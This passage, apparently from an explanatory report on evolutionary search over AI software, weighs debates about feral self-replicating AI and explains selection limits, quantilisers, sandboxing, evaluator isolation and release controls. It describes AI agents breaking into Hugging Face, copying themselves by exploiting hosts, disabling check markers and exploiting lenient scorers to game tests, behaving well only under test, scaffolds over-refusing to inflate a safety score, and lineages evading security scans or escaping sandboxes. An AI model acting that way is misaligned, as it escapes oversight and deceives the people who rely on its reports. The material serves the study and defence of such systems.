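The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger is uncertain. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that regulation should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

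Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can cause harm as well as prevent it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and that pausing the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots caused deaths. He allows for a stronger precautionary principle when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, but doubts that expertise in building AI qualifies someone to predict what it will want.

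Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Few people want to release them, so a ban would impose little burden and is easy to justify even if the danger is unlikely. The argument over precaution matters more for more burdensome measures, such as the central control over all AI reproduction that Müller's group recommends.

They also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19, though neither version of it shows how likely AI is to go feral. The researchers asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. The researchers replied that they meant stricter regulation could have constrained the known routes by which animal diseases reach people. Boudry doubts that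 anyone knew all those routes.

### Does breeding for capability weaken control?

Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs because developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species.

Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control, though they now beat every human player. He thinks a desire to dominate arises only if someone programs it or if thousands of generations of blind selection favour it. The chess example shows that greater ability in one task needn't weaken control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and Boudry and Friederich themselves note that it has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. An agent that writes software and uses accounts has abilities that would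 also help it get around restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The Price equation implies that selecting for capability lowers controllability if more capable variants tend to be less controllable. Suppose the correlation between the two traits is −0.2 among an AI company's agents. If the company picks the most capable of 100 agents, that agent will be 2.5 standard deviations above average in capability and about 0.5 below average in controllability. Even a weak correlation could matter if the company repeats this selection over many rounds.

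The company could offset this by including controllability in the score:

score = capability + w × controllability

With a correlation of −0.2, selection stops lowering controllability when w is 0.2 and raises it when w is larger. Capable AI can therefore stay controllable if developers also reward control. As evidence that this is already happening, Boudry cites companies' competition to offer well-behaved products and newer models' better scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend.

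The calculation assumes that the company can measure controllability. If capable agents behave well only when they recognise a test, giving the test more weight won't help. The crucial question is whether tests of control remain reliable as agents become more capable, and neither side offers measurements that settle it.

#### Rare failures

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour because people can't understand their inner workings. Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also selected by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

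The comparison leaves out how many identical copies an AI can have. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tasks on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 test tasks without one. If the company runs enough copies to perform a million tasks a day, it can expect about ten such mistakes daily. A dog with an equally rare fault would perform too few tasks for the fault to matter much, and its puppies would not all inherit it exactly.

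#### Can an AI deceive without wanting anything?

Müller's group also worries that a deceptive AI could gain influence over people, use that influence to acquire new abilities, and eventually copy itself with heritable changes. Boudry considers this a misuse of the word "deception". A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to fool predators, but its genes spread if the trick works. He argues that a released language model's future copies, by contrast, don't depend on whether its lies succeed. On this view, the model only imitates deceptive text that people have written.

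This is a reasonable objection to treating every false statement as evidence of a hidden motive. But the feedback that Boudry requires can exist during training. When El and Zou trained models on the sales pitches that a simulated audience preferred, misleading claims became slightly more common. The changes to the models persisted because the pitches succeeded, just as the moth's pattern persists because it fools predators, and no model had to want to survive. The experiment is still far from producing an AI that deceives people to copy itself, and it took place in a breeder setting, where the researchers could have penalised false claims.

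### Are computer viruses a reassuring precedent?

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He doesn't expect this to be catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses. Attackers have released self-copying programs for decades, and defenders have always adapted before the programs infected every computer. He expects a similar arms race, in which obedient AIs hunt the feral ones.

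The history of computer viruses shows that self-copying alone isn't enough to take over the internet, but it provides little evidence about evolving software, because most viruses don't evolve. Ray argued in the 1990s that computer viruses could copy themselves but were unlikely ever to evolve, since random changes almost always break machine code. *The Selfish Machine?* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they have no source of variation. Some viruses change their own code to disguise themselves, but people design the disguise and usually write the next version too.

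A language model could supply the missing variation, because it can often rewrite a program without breaking it. An AI that could revise its own copying method would therefore differ from past viruses in the way that matters most for evolution. It might also be easier to find, because a capable AI model needs far more memory and computing power than a virus, which can be a tiny file that runs unnoticed on an ordinary laptop.

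#### How imperfect defences select for resistance

Müller and colleagues point out that defences can cause selection, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a security scan. The scan removes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones.

| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share that are hidden |
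|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first scan | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one scan | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| After two scans | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After three scans | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The scans have removed nearly all the copies, but almost every survivor can evade the next scan. If the survivors multiply, the defenders will need a different method.

Resistance can spread only if some copies already have it or can acquire it. At the same rate of one hidden copy in 10,000, a population of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case repeated scans could eliminate the population unless a resistant copy arose in time. Outbreaks are therefore easier to end when they are small or when the software can't change. An AI that could recognise the scan and redesign itself in response wouldn't need a chance mutation.

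Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This offers people limited reassurance, because a feral AI's host would be computers. It could use people's electricity or damage hospital systems, and its own survival might not suffer until much later. He also says that a feral AI could win permanently only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very unlikely. It could still do serious harm before people stopped it.

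### What an independent lineage would need

Rana and Singh list five properties that regulators should check when deciding whether an AI system could evolve:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one generation to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as profit, popularity or avoiding detection.
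- It has access to an environment, for example through a browser, rented computers or a company's internal systems.

Many current systems have several of these properties without being independent. For instance, a company's coding agent may save new skills and have internet access while people decide how many copies to run. On the first property, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves. The researchers say this ability did not come from evolution.

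A lineage must also replace its losses. It tends to grow if each copy leaves more than one successor on average before someone removes it, and it dies out if each leaves fewer. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run, earns $60, and puts the remaining $10 into a shared fund. If a new copy costs $300 to set up, each running copy pays for a new one every 30 days. If people shut copies down after an average of 20 days, each one pays for an average of only 0.67 successors, and a lineage of 100 copies falls to about two after ten generations, even though every copy earns more than it costs to run. If copies last an average of 45 days instead, each one pays for an average of 1.5 successors, and the lineage grows to nearly 5,800 after ten generations.

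The lineage could avoid the running costs by using stolen computers, but their owners would then have a reason to look for it. Earning money through honest work attracts less attention, though customers, banks and server companies can all refuse to deal with the lineage.

A software lineage that covered its own costs could still consist of identical copies. It would then spread like an ordinary computer virus and couldn't adapt to defences.

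#### Three scenarios for "digital proto-life"

Ulrich, of the University of Pennsylvania, uses invented scenarios to explore how ordinary software might acquire these properties without reaching human-level intelligence. He calls the results "digital proto-life".

- **Lamarck** is about coding agents that modify themselves. Agents of this kind already produce their own variation, and an improvement that one of them makes can be inherited directly. They would still need a way to pay for computers and start new copies.
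- **Remora** is about companion chatbots that seek resources. Users who are fond of a chatbot may keep paying for it and object if its maker tries to withdraw it. Versions that encourage attachment could therefore last longer and spread further than versions that don't.
- **Mycelium** is about trading bots that operate through a DAO-LLC, a registered company whose decisions are made largely by software rules. Such a company could hold money and sign contracts, so the bots could pay for servers without a person approving each payment.

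Ulrich suggests that populations like these could accumulate computing budgets, emotional bonds and legal leverage. The scenarios illustrate how this could happen but give no evidence of how likely it is. In each scenario, people would probably keep some control at first. A programmer could reject an agent's change, a user could cancel a subscription, and a court could freeze a company's account. The companion chatbot scenario shows how people could gradually give up this control even if the software never escapes, because a popular product can keep running without a security breach.

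#### Who would build the computers?

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. No AI comes close to this, because people still mine the materials, manufacture the chips, repair the machines and supply the electricity.

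This is a strong reason to doubt that machines could soon replace people altogether, but software can spread without building hardware. Biological viruses reproduce using cells they didn't build, and Tierra's parasites copied themselves using other programs' copying routines. A feral lineage would need only enough access to machines that people already maintain. Its dependence on those machines would also be a weakness, because their owners could switch off the ones it was using if they could identify them.

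## How can the strength of the search be limited?

Whoever runs a search can select less strictly or change what a variant must do to survive. Selecting less strictly keeps the result closer to what the variation operator would produce without selection. Changing the criterion lets the search go just as far, but in a safer direction if the new criterion is good. Both usually reduce performance somewhat.

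### Testing fewer candidates

In best-of-n, the simplest form of selection, a language model writes n versions of the sorting function, the evaluator scores them, and the company keeps the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the chosen version becomes less like a typical one.

Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, they compare its probability after selection with its probability before, then average over the outputs that selection produces:

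distance = average of ln(probability after selection / probability before)

The unit is the nat. At 0 nats selection has changed nothing, and at 1 nat it has made its typical output about 2.7 times as likely. For best-of-n, the distance has a simple upper limit:

distance ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 100 candidates this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, which corresponds to a typical factor of 37.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible candidates that score below a given one. For a random candidate, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The probability that all n candidates fall below u is uⁿ, so the winner's density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is the factor by which selection has changed that candidate's probability. The winner's average ln u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of this factor is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

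*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers treat as the exact distance, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the evaluator prefers one of them. However many answers the company samples, selection can at most double the probability of the preferred answer, so the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when the same output rarely appears twice, as with long programs.

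| Candidates | Distance (at most) | Chance of outscoring a random candidate (at most) | Chance of returning a one-in-a-million harmful candidate (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 91% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The third column uses the formula n/(n + 1), another result from Beirami and colleagues. The last column follows because best-of-n can return a harmful candidate only if at least one of the n draws produced it. Reducing the number of candidates from 100 to 10 makes harm ten times less likely, and the winner still outscores a random candidate about nine times in ten.

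These limits cover a single round. An evolutionary search starts each round from earlier winners, so the factors multiply. Suppose random choices would end in a harmful program once in a million times, whether over two rounds or ten. Two rounds of best-of-100 can multiply the probability of any particular line of descent by at most 10,000, which keeps the chance of harm below 1%. Ten rounds can multiply it by up to 100¹⁰, so the limit no longer restricts the chance of harm.

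### Knowing when to stop

A search should stop when further selection no longer improves what the designer wants, but the designer can't tell from the score when that happens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which true value peaks while the score continues to rise. There may be no such peak. True value can keep rising, in which case stopping early forgoes improvements, or fall from the start, in which case any selection does harm. It can also fall and then recover, in which case stopping at the first decline misses the recovery.

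*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that as n grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n selection on GSM8k, a set of school-level maths problems, rose and then fell. With the paper's own method, "caution", accuracy kept improving as n grew. Caution applies pessimism, the principle of assuming that an uncertain estimate is too high. If this works on other tasks, designers could correct the score and go on searching instead of stopping early.

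Finding the peak requires some measure of true value. Maths problems have known answers, but for product descriptions or customer emails, people would have to judge samples from several stages of the search. This is practical because they need to judge only a few variants per stage. This method still doesn't help against an exploit that appears almost immediately, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that stopped writing the markers, which needed only two modifications.

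### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which uses a score without choosing the candidate that maximises it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser begins with a base distribution, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from a top share, such as 1%.

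Call the base distribution γ and the top share q. The quantiliser gives each candidate a the probability

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top share, and 0 otherwise

No candidate is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c(a) is the harm that a candidate does, and is never negative, adding up over all candidates gives

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of a random draw from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the expected harm from quantilising is at most 100 times that of a random draw.

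Suppose one candidate in a million is harmful. A quantiliser that samples at random from the top 1% will return it with a probability of at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. A maximiser that considers every candidate will always choose the harmful one if it has the highest score. The quantiliser's limit holds even then, and nobody needs to know which candidate is harmful or why.

In practice, the company could generate 1,000 variants and pick one at random from the ten fastest. On average, one such batch in 1,000 contains a harmful variant. Even if that variant always makes the top ten, the company picks it only one time in ten, so the chance of picking a harmful variant is again one in 10,000.

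A 1% quantiliser, which picks at random from the top 1% of candidates, usually yields a lower score than picking the best candidate. If scores follow a bell curve, its picks average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million candidates averages 4.9. If only one candidate in a million is good enough for the company, the quantiliser will almost never pick it.

#### Quantilising compared with best-of-n

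Best-of-100 has the same limit of one in 10,000, but its winner averages only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. According to MIRI, quantilising is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. For the limit to hold for every possible kind of harm, a strategy can't make any candidate more than 1/q times as likely, since all the harm might lie in that one candidate. The average score is then highest when the top candidates get as much probability as the limit allows and the others get none.

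Best-of-n does better than quantilising, however, when the two are compared by distance in nats. Beirami and colleagues analysed a procedure that draws candidates until one passes a threshold. If 1% of candidates pass, this is the same as quantilising from the top 1%. Its distance is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with at most 3.6 for best-of-100. They found that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between distance and the chance of outscoring a random candidate. Best-of-n is therefore better for preserving a model's ordinary behaviour, but a quantiliser is better for guarding against a rare disaster.

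#### Why the starting distribution must be safe

A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of candidates can multiply the risk already in the base distribution by at most 100. If one candidate in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of selecting a harmful one is at most 10%. If one in 100 is harmful, the upper limit is 100%, so the method no longer guarantees any safety.

The source of the candidates therefore matters as much as how strictly the company selects among them. Ordinary edits by careful engineers may rarely be harmful, but a language model that has learned to exploit tests may often propose exploits. The risk from such a model's edits is also hard to estimate, because tests rarely reveal uncommon harms.

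A starting distribution can also contain other optimisers. A common objection to accepting any "good enough" option is that building a maximiser may itself be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is unlikely to build one if doing so is rare in its base distribution. It may be rare among typical human actions, but this reply is less convincing for code written by a language model. For example, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result came from a program that ran its own search.

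#### Repeated choices and hidden benefits

Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose one edit copies customer records to a shared folder, and a later edit makes the folder public. Each is harmless alone. If the company quantilises each edit separately at 1%, it can make the harmful pair 10,000 times as likely as random choices would. With three edits quantilised separately, a sequence that random choices would produce once in a million times could become certain. Quantilising over whole sequences would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

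The guarantee also doesn't cover lost benefits. Suppose one edit in 1,000 brings a benefit of 1,000 points, another one in 1,000 does 1,000 points of damage, and the score reflects neither. Choosing edits at random breaks even on average. If all the damaging edits reach the top 1% and none of the beneficial ones do, quantilising loses an average of 100 points per edit.

The essay *when to use quantilization* separates the cases by what the score leaves out:

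- If candidates can be much worse than they look but not better, quantilising gives the best guarantee.
- If the hidden damage has a known limit, maximising the score may be preferable, because the designer can lose only that much.
- If hidden effects can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

A faster sorting function probably belongs in the first group, since an edit is more likely to have an unnoticed fault than an unnoticed benefit. A system that makes long-term business decisions may belong in the last group. According to the essay, quantilising is useful only if a modest improvement on the demonstrations is enough, and it is unclear whether important real tasks meet its conditions.

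### Held-out tests and hard constraints

Krueger and colleagues' context swapping and Harris's objective tests both change what selection rewards. A held-out test leaves the search unchanged and checks the winner on cases that played no part in selecting it. But it protects less the more it is reused. Suppose a faulty program has a 10% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. If the company submits 20 faulty winners from different runs and installs any that passes, it has an 88% chance of installing at least one faulty program. The held-out test has then become another round of selection, so the company needs new cases.

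A hard constraint rejects a variant however well it does otherwise. In a weighted score, by contrast, a large gain in speed can compensate for a small leak of customer data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows how to get nearly the same effect as a constraint by subtracting a large penalty:

score = usefulness − λ × (amount by which harm exceeds the limit)

Suppose usefulness ranges from 0 to 10 and the penalty λ is 100 points per unit of harm above the limit. A candidate that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 loses more than 10 points, so its score is negative. Any candidate within the limit scores at least 0. If the batch contains at least one candidate within the limit, the winner can't exceed the limit by more than 0.1.

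If the batch contains no safe candidate, the procedure still returns an unsafe one, so the company also needs a rule that lets the procedure return nothing. The argument also assumes accurate measurements of harm. A candidate whose harm goes unnoticed receives no penalty, and a larger batch is more likely to contain such a candidate. The paper therefore warns that adding candidates may stop helping when the estimates contain errors. In its experiments, choosing from ten responses produced safe ones over 90% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier safety-training method.

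Constraints are particularly important when an agent edits its own scaffold, because it may delete the safety rules written there. The system in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) accepts only edits to the scaffold and keeps every safeguard in parts that the agent can't modify. It also scans records of the agent's work for reward hacking. The paper recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

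*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each new agent is validated before it edits the next one and bad traits are caught before they affect later generations. The paper reports no results for this suggestion, since its benchmarks measured capability. The paper also describes human oversight of the whole process as a key safeguard, but clearly insufficient by itself if the system changes the model's weights as well as its scaffold.

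### Proof as a condition of survival

Tests check some inputs, while a proof can cover them all. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, called a specification. For a sorting program f, the specification could be:

for every list L, f(L) is in order and contains exactly the same records as L

A search can require such a proof before a variant survives. The proof may be hard to find, but it is usually quick to check, and checking it doesn't require trusting whatever wrote the program.

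CryptOpt, a research tool for speeding up cryptographic code, combines evolution with proof. It makes small random changes to a program, such as reordering its instructions, then times each variant on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. The changes are supposed to preserve the program's behaviour, but a bug in the search could break it, so a separate checker has to prove that the winning program computes the same mathematical function as the original.

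The checker has itself been formally verified, so an error in the search can't lead it to accept a wrong function. It works with Fiat Cryptography, a verified system that turns high-level descriptions of cryptographic calculations into fast code. All major web browsers use code from Fiat Cryptography for parts of secure browsing. CryptOpt has set speed records for some algorithms on some processors, so a strict requirement needn't prevent a search from finding very fast programs.

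No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. CryptOpt avoids this problem because its developers designed the search and the checker together, so that the checker should accept every valid program the search produces. A language model could propose bolder changes, and the same kind of checker could verify them, but the checker might reject some correct programs because it couldn't find a proof.

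#### What a proof leaves out

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. If the company had required only that the output be sorted, a program that always returned an empty list would have passed, as one did in the tests that Lehman and colleagues describe. Requiring the output to contain the same records as the input rules out that program, but the specification still doesn't limit memory use or forbid a program from saving a copy of the records in a shared folder.

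A proof also relies on a model of the machine. Thompson's evolved circuit seemed to use physical effects between its cells that a normal circuit description omits, and a proof based on such a description would have missed them. Ordinary processors isolate software from such effects much better, but details such as how long a calculation takes can still reveal secret data.

The greatest limitation of proof is that many goals have no precise specification. Mathematicians can define a sorted list exactly, but nobody has done the same for a fair reply to a customer or an honest advertisement. For an agent with accounts and tools, proof can support narrower rules, such as never issuing a refund above $100 without approval, but the agent might still refund $99 to the wrong person.

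### Selecting for capability and safety together

When safety has no precise definition, a search can include a measured safety score among its goals. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) evolved scaffolds that coordinate several language model agents. They started with seven scaffolds designed by people. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote ten new ones per generation, each by changing an existing scaffold or combining two.

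Each scaffold received a capability score from a standard benchmark and a safety score from its responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The system grouped scaffolds with similar code and chose parents from each group's Pareto front. A scaffold is on this front if no other in the group does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Rosser and Foerster therefore didn't need to decide during the search how to weigh capability against safety.

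The search ran for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The safety score rose by 79.4% on average. For each measure, the table compares the highest score among the original scaffolds with the score of the evolved scaffold that had the best combined result.

| Benchmark in the search | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
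|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 87.2 → 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 |

Safety more than doubled in two of the three runs behind the average and rose by about a fifth in the third. In the DROP run, the safest scaffold scored 16 points below the best original on capability, although Rosser and Foerster say that the search maintained or improved capability. Another scaffold from that run scored 79.0 on DROP but only 46.4 on safety. The search produced a better range of scaffolds, but someone still had to choose between them.

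Some scaffolds exploited the safety score. One reached 95.2% partly by refusing questions, since "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is always a safe answer. Its helpfulness was 49.6%, about 43% below the best original scaffold. Rosser and Foerster detected this because they measured helpfulness separately, and they excluded such scaffolds when selecting the best. The MMLU scaffold in the table also lost 11 points of helpfulness, so more frequent refusals may explain part of its safety gain.

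#### The adversarial mode

Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score, so the search rewarded harmful answers as well as capability on DROP. They didn't tell the language model to write unsafe scaffolds. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the test prompts. It scored 67.7 on DROP, within the range of the original scaffolds, so a capability test alone would have given no reason to reject it.

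Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The most harmful original scaffold already gave unsafe answers to 76.8% of the prompts. Each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the difference after the search could be due to chance. When they selected for capability alone, safety improved slightly, although other tasks might reward unsafe shortcuts more.

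### Giving the variation operator values

Instead of changing the score, a designer can change which variants the operator proposes. Liang and colleagues tested whether a short statement of values in a coding agent's instructions affects the programs it writes. They based four statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values:

- **Openness to change** favours bold transformations over small, safe adjustments.
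- **Conservation** is its opposite in Schwartz's theory and favours stability.
- **Self-enhancement** emphasises achievement.
- **Self-transcendence** emphasises concern for others.

One control group received a sentence saying that the agent had no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. The agent used Claude Opus 5 and worked on six tasks, including circle packing, a contest problem and two games. Each combination of task and instructions had ten runs. The system restored the original statement before every session, so the agent couldn't gradually rewrite it.

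Liang and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run from one group outscores a run from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Across all tasks, openness had a delta of +0.38 against no values, so runs with openness would score higher in about 69% of comparisons if there were no ties. The deltas for conservation and self-transcendence were −0.27 and −0.16. Self-enhancement and the irrelevant text made no clear difference, so the effects didn't come just from longer instructions.

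Openness also produced longer and more complex programs, which received lower average ratings for maintainability on the two tasks examined in detail. On the contest problem, every openness run adopted a new search method and scored higher than all the conservation runs, which kept a column-based one. A company that wants code its engineers can review might still prefer conservation despite the lower scores.

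This method also matters for quantilisers, because a value statement changes the distribution from which candidates come. But the experiment measured performance and code structure, so it doesn't show that values make that distribution safer. Liang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that an agent is safe or that its values are ethically better. The effect of a statement may also depend on the model, since openness still beat conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet but not with Claude Haiku.

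When the agent could revise its own values on the contest problem, the differences between groups shrank to about a third of what they had been. The value statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task. A designer who relies on a value statement to restrain a search therefore has to keep the statement fixed.

### Dividing work into bounded tasks

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes limits on the whole task instead of on each selection step. Drexler argues that AI could provide a very wide range of services, including AI development, without a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. Each system would perform a task with a limited scope, a deadline and a fixed amount of resources, then deliver its result.

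For the sorting company, one task might be to speed up a single function within two hours and 500 tests. The search returns a file and ends. A separate system checks the program for faults, and a person decides whether to install it and what to work on next. Any influence an evolved program gained after the two hours would not raise its score, so there is little selection pressure for programs that gain it.

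Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a system more predictable. If a task rewards speed and low cost, selection tends to remove whatever the task doesn't need. This argument is plausible only if the score covers the important effects.

A series of bounded tasks can also add up to an unbounded process. If each search starts from the archive the last one left, a harmful trait can persist even though every search ends on time. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a saved skill library was enough to carry harmful steps into a new session. The limits therefore have to cover what one task passes to the next, as well as how long each task runs.

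#### The pressure to remove the bounds

The main objection to limiting the search is that competition favours systems with fewer limits. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that AIs that only advise people will be less useful and less economically valuable than AIs that act for themselves. An agent can respond without waiting for a person, and it can choose actions that give it the information it needs. If one shop approves every page change by hand while its rival lets software make 100 changes a day, the first shop has a reason to drop the approval step. Hendrycks's argument about companies that hand over decisions relies on the same competitive pressure.

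The strength of this pressure depends on how much the bounds reduce the benefit of the search. AlphaEvolve's searches already have a marked region of code, an evaluator and a budget, and they have produced valuable results within those limits. When the product is a file that will be used for months, a few hours of review is a short delay. When the work is continuous, as with customer service or defence against hackers, waiting for approval can remove much of the benefit.

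A narrow scope can also prevent improvements. For 2048, one of the games they used, Liang and colleagues ran a second version in which the agent could adjust settings but not replace the program's main search engine. Average scores then changed little from session to session, and the choice of values mattered less than half as much. The restriction made the outcome more predictable but removed most of the agent's opportunity to improve the program. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to lift such a restriction first, unless its rivals had to accept the same limit.

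## How can evolved software be isolated and its copying controlled?

Limits on selection can fail without anyone noticing, so the people who run a search also need to restrict what its variants can reach and decide which of them to copy.

### Testing a variant in isolation

The sorting company could test each variant as follows:

1. It starts a fresh container, a closed-off part of the computer with its own files and processes, and puts in only the variant and an unsorted test file.
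2. It gives the container no network connection, so the variant can't send out customer records or fetch new code.
3. It lets the variant read the few host files it needs, but not write to any of them.
4. It limits the variant's memory, processing power, number of processes and running time.
5. A separate program outside the container checks the output and records the score. The company then deletes the container.

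Liu and colleagues used a similar set-up for the Mendel Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. Editing and testing took place in isolated containers with no network access, and the agents could read the host's files but not change them.

A limit can fail if it measures the wrong resource. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair search that limited each variant's processor time and produced programs that slept forever, which used none. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports a strict limit of this kind for every run.

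Variants that exchange data can also harm one another even when they run in separate containers. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Containers would not have prevented this, because the players still had to exchange moves. The organisers would have needed to reject moves beyond a certain distance.

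*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents. In its container version, the agent has no special privileges and can run at most 200 processes, with fixed limits on memory and processing power. It can read the original project but has to work on its own copy, and its changes reach the original only through a merge on the host.

This sandbox sends network traffic through a separate program that allows connections only to listed sites. Each listed site is a possible way out. The list includes GitHub, where people share code, so an agent that obtained a GitHub password might be able to publish a copy of itself there.

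Containers on one machine also share the core of its operating system, and a bug in that core could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it shares less with the host. *Steerability via constraints* treats containers as the weaker barrier and uses them only for work that needs a graphics processor, which is awkward to connect to a virtual machine. The difference may matter for capable agents, since in one of the self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, language models exploited weaknesses in host computers.

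### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A container protects the score only if the scoring process is outside it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools, skills and notes but can't write to the kernel, the part of the system that holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. Anything that would let the agent change its own score should be kept there.

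The kernel also keeps its own record of the agent's tool use. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the agents' code wrote the markers that the check relied on, and one variant stopped writing them.

Even if variants can't edit the evaluator, it can still be wrong. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring program that rewarded the wrong direction. The system's checks, which included tests on known cases and an audit by an agent that looked for exploits, didn't catch this.

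### What changes when a variant is released

The Mendel Gödel Machine's agents evolved in a sandbox and have no isolation of their own. Anyone who downloads the public code could therefore run a self-modifying agent with full internet access and a company's passwords. Liu and colleagues discourage this and call for a new safety review before any use outside the sandbox. They warn that access to live systems, outside services or writable storage could let unintended changes spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse.

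The researchers also acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. High benchmark scores therefore give a user little reason to think the agents are safe to release.

#### Human approval

A person can approve every release if there are few of them. The sorting company needs only one decision at the end of a search, however many variants the search tested. But if an agent saves 30 new skills a day and each takes ten minutes to read, a reviewer needs five hours a day to read them all.

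Ganesan's system leaves most of this work to the kernel. The kernel rejects a change to the scaffold if it touches more than 12 files, raises the cost by more than half, or lowers the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tests. If a change raises the score by more than 0.3, a person must review it before the system uses it. This rule is sensible because a very large gain can be a sign of an exploit, as it was for Feldt's aircraft brakes. There is little evidence of how well these rules work. The agent tried only once to adopt working notes it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected them because of their cost.

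#### Signatures and revocation

A company can use digital signatures to show which variants it has approved. It uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of a program, and other computers check the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the program makes the signature invalid, so a variant that has rewritten itself can't run on computers that require a valid signature. The company can also revoke a variant by adding it to a list that those computers check.

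A signature shows only that the holder of the key approved a variant, not that the variant is safe. It has no effect on a computer whose owner has switched off signature checking. For an agent that learns, the signature has to cover more than the program. If the agent stores its skills in a separate file, it can start behaving very differently while its program still has a valid signature.

#### Lineage records and rollback

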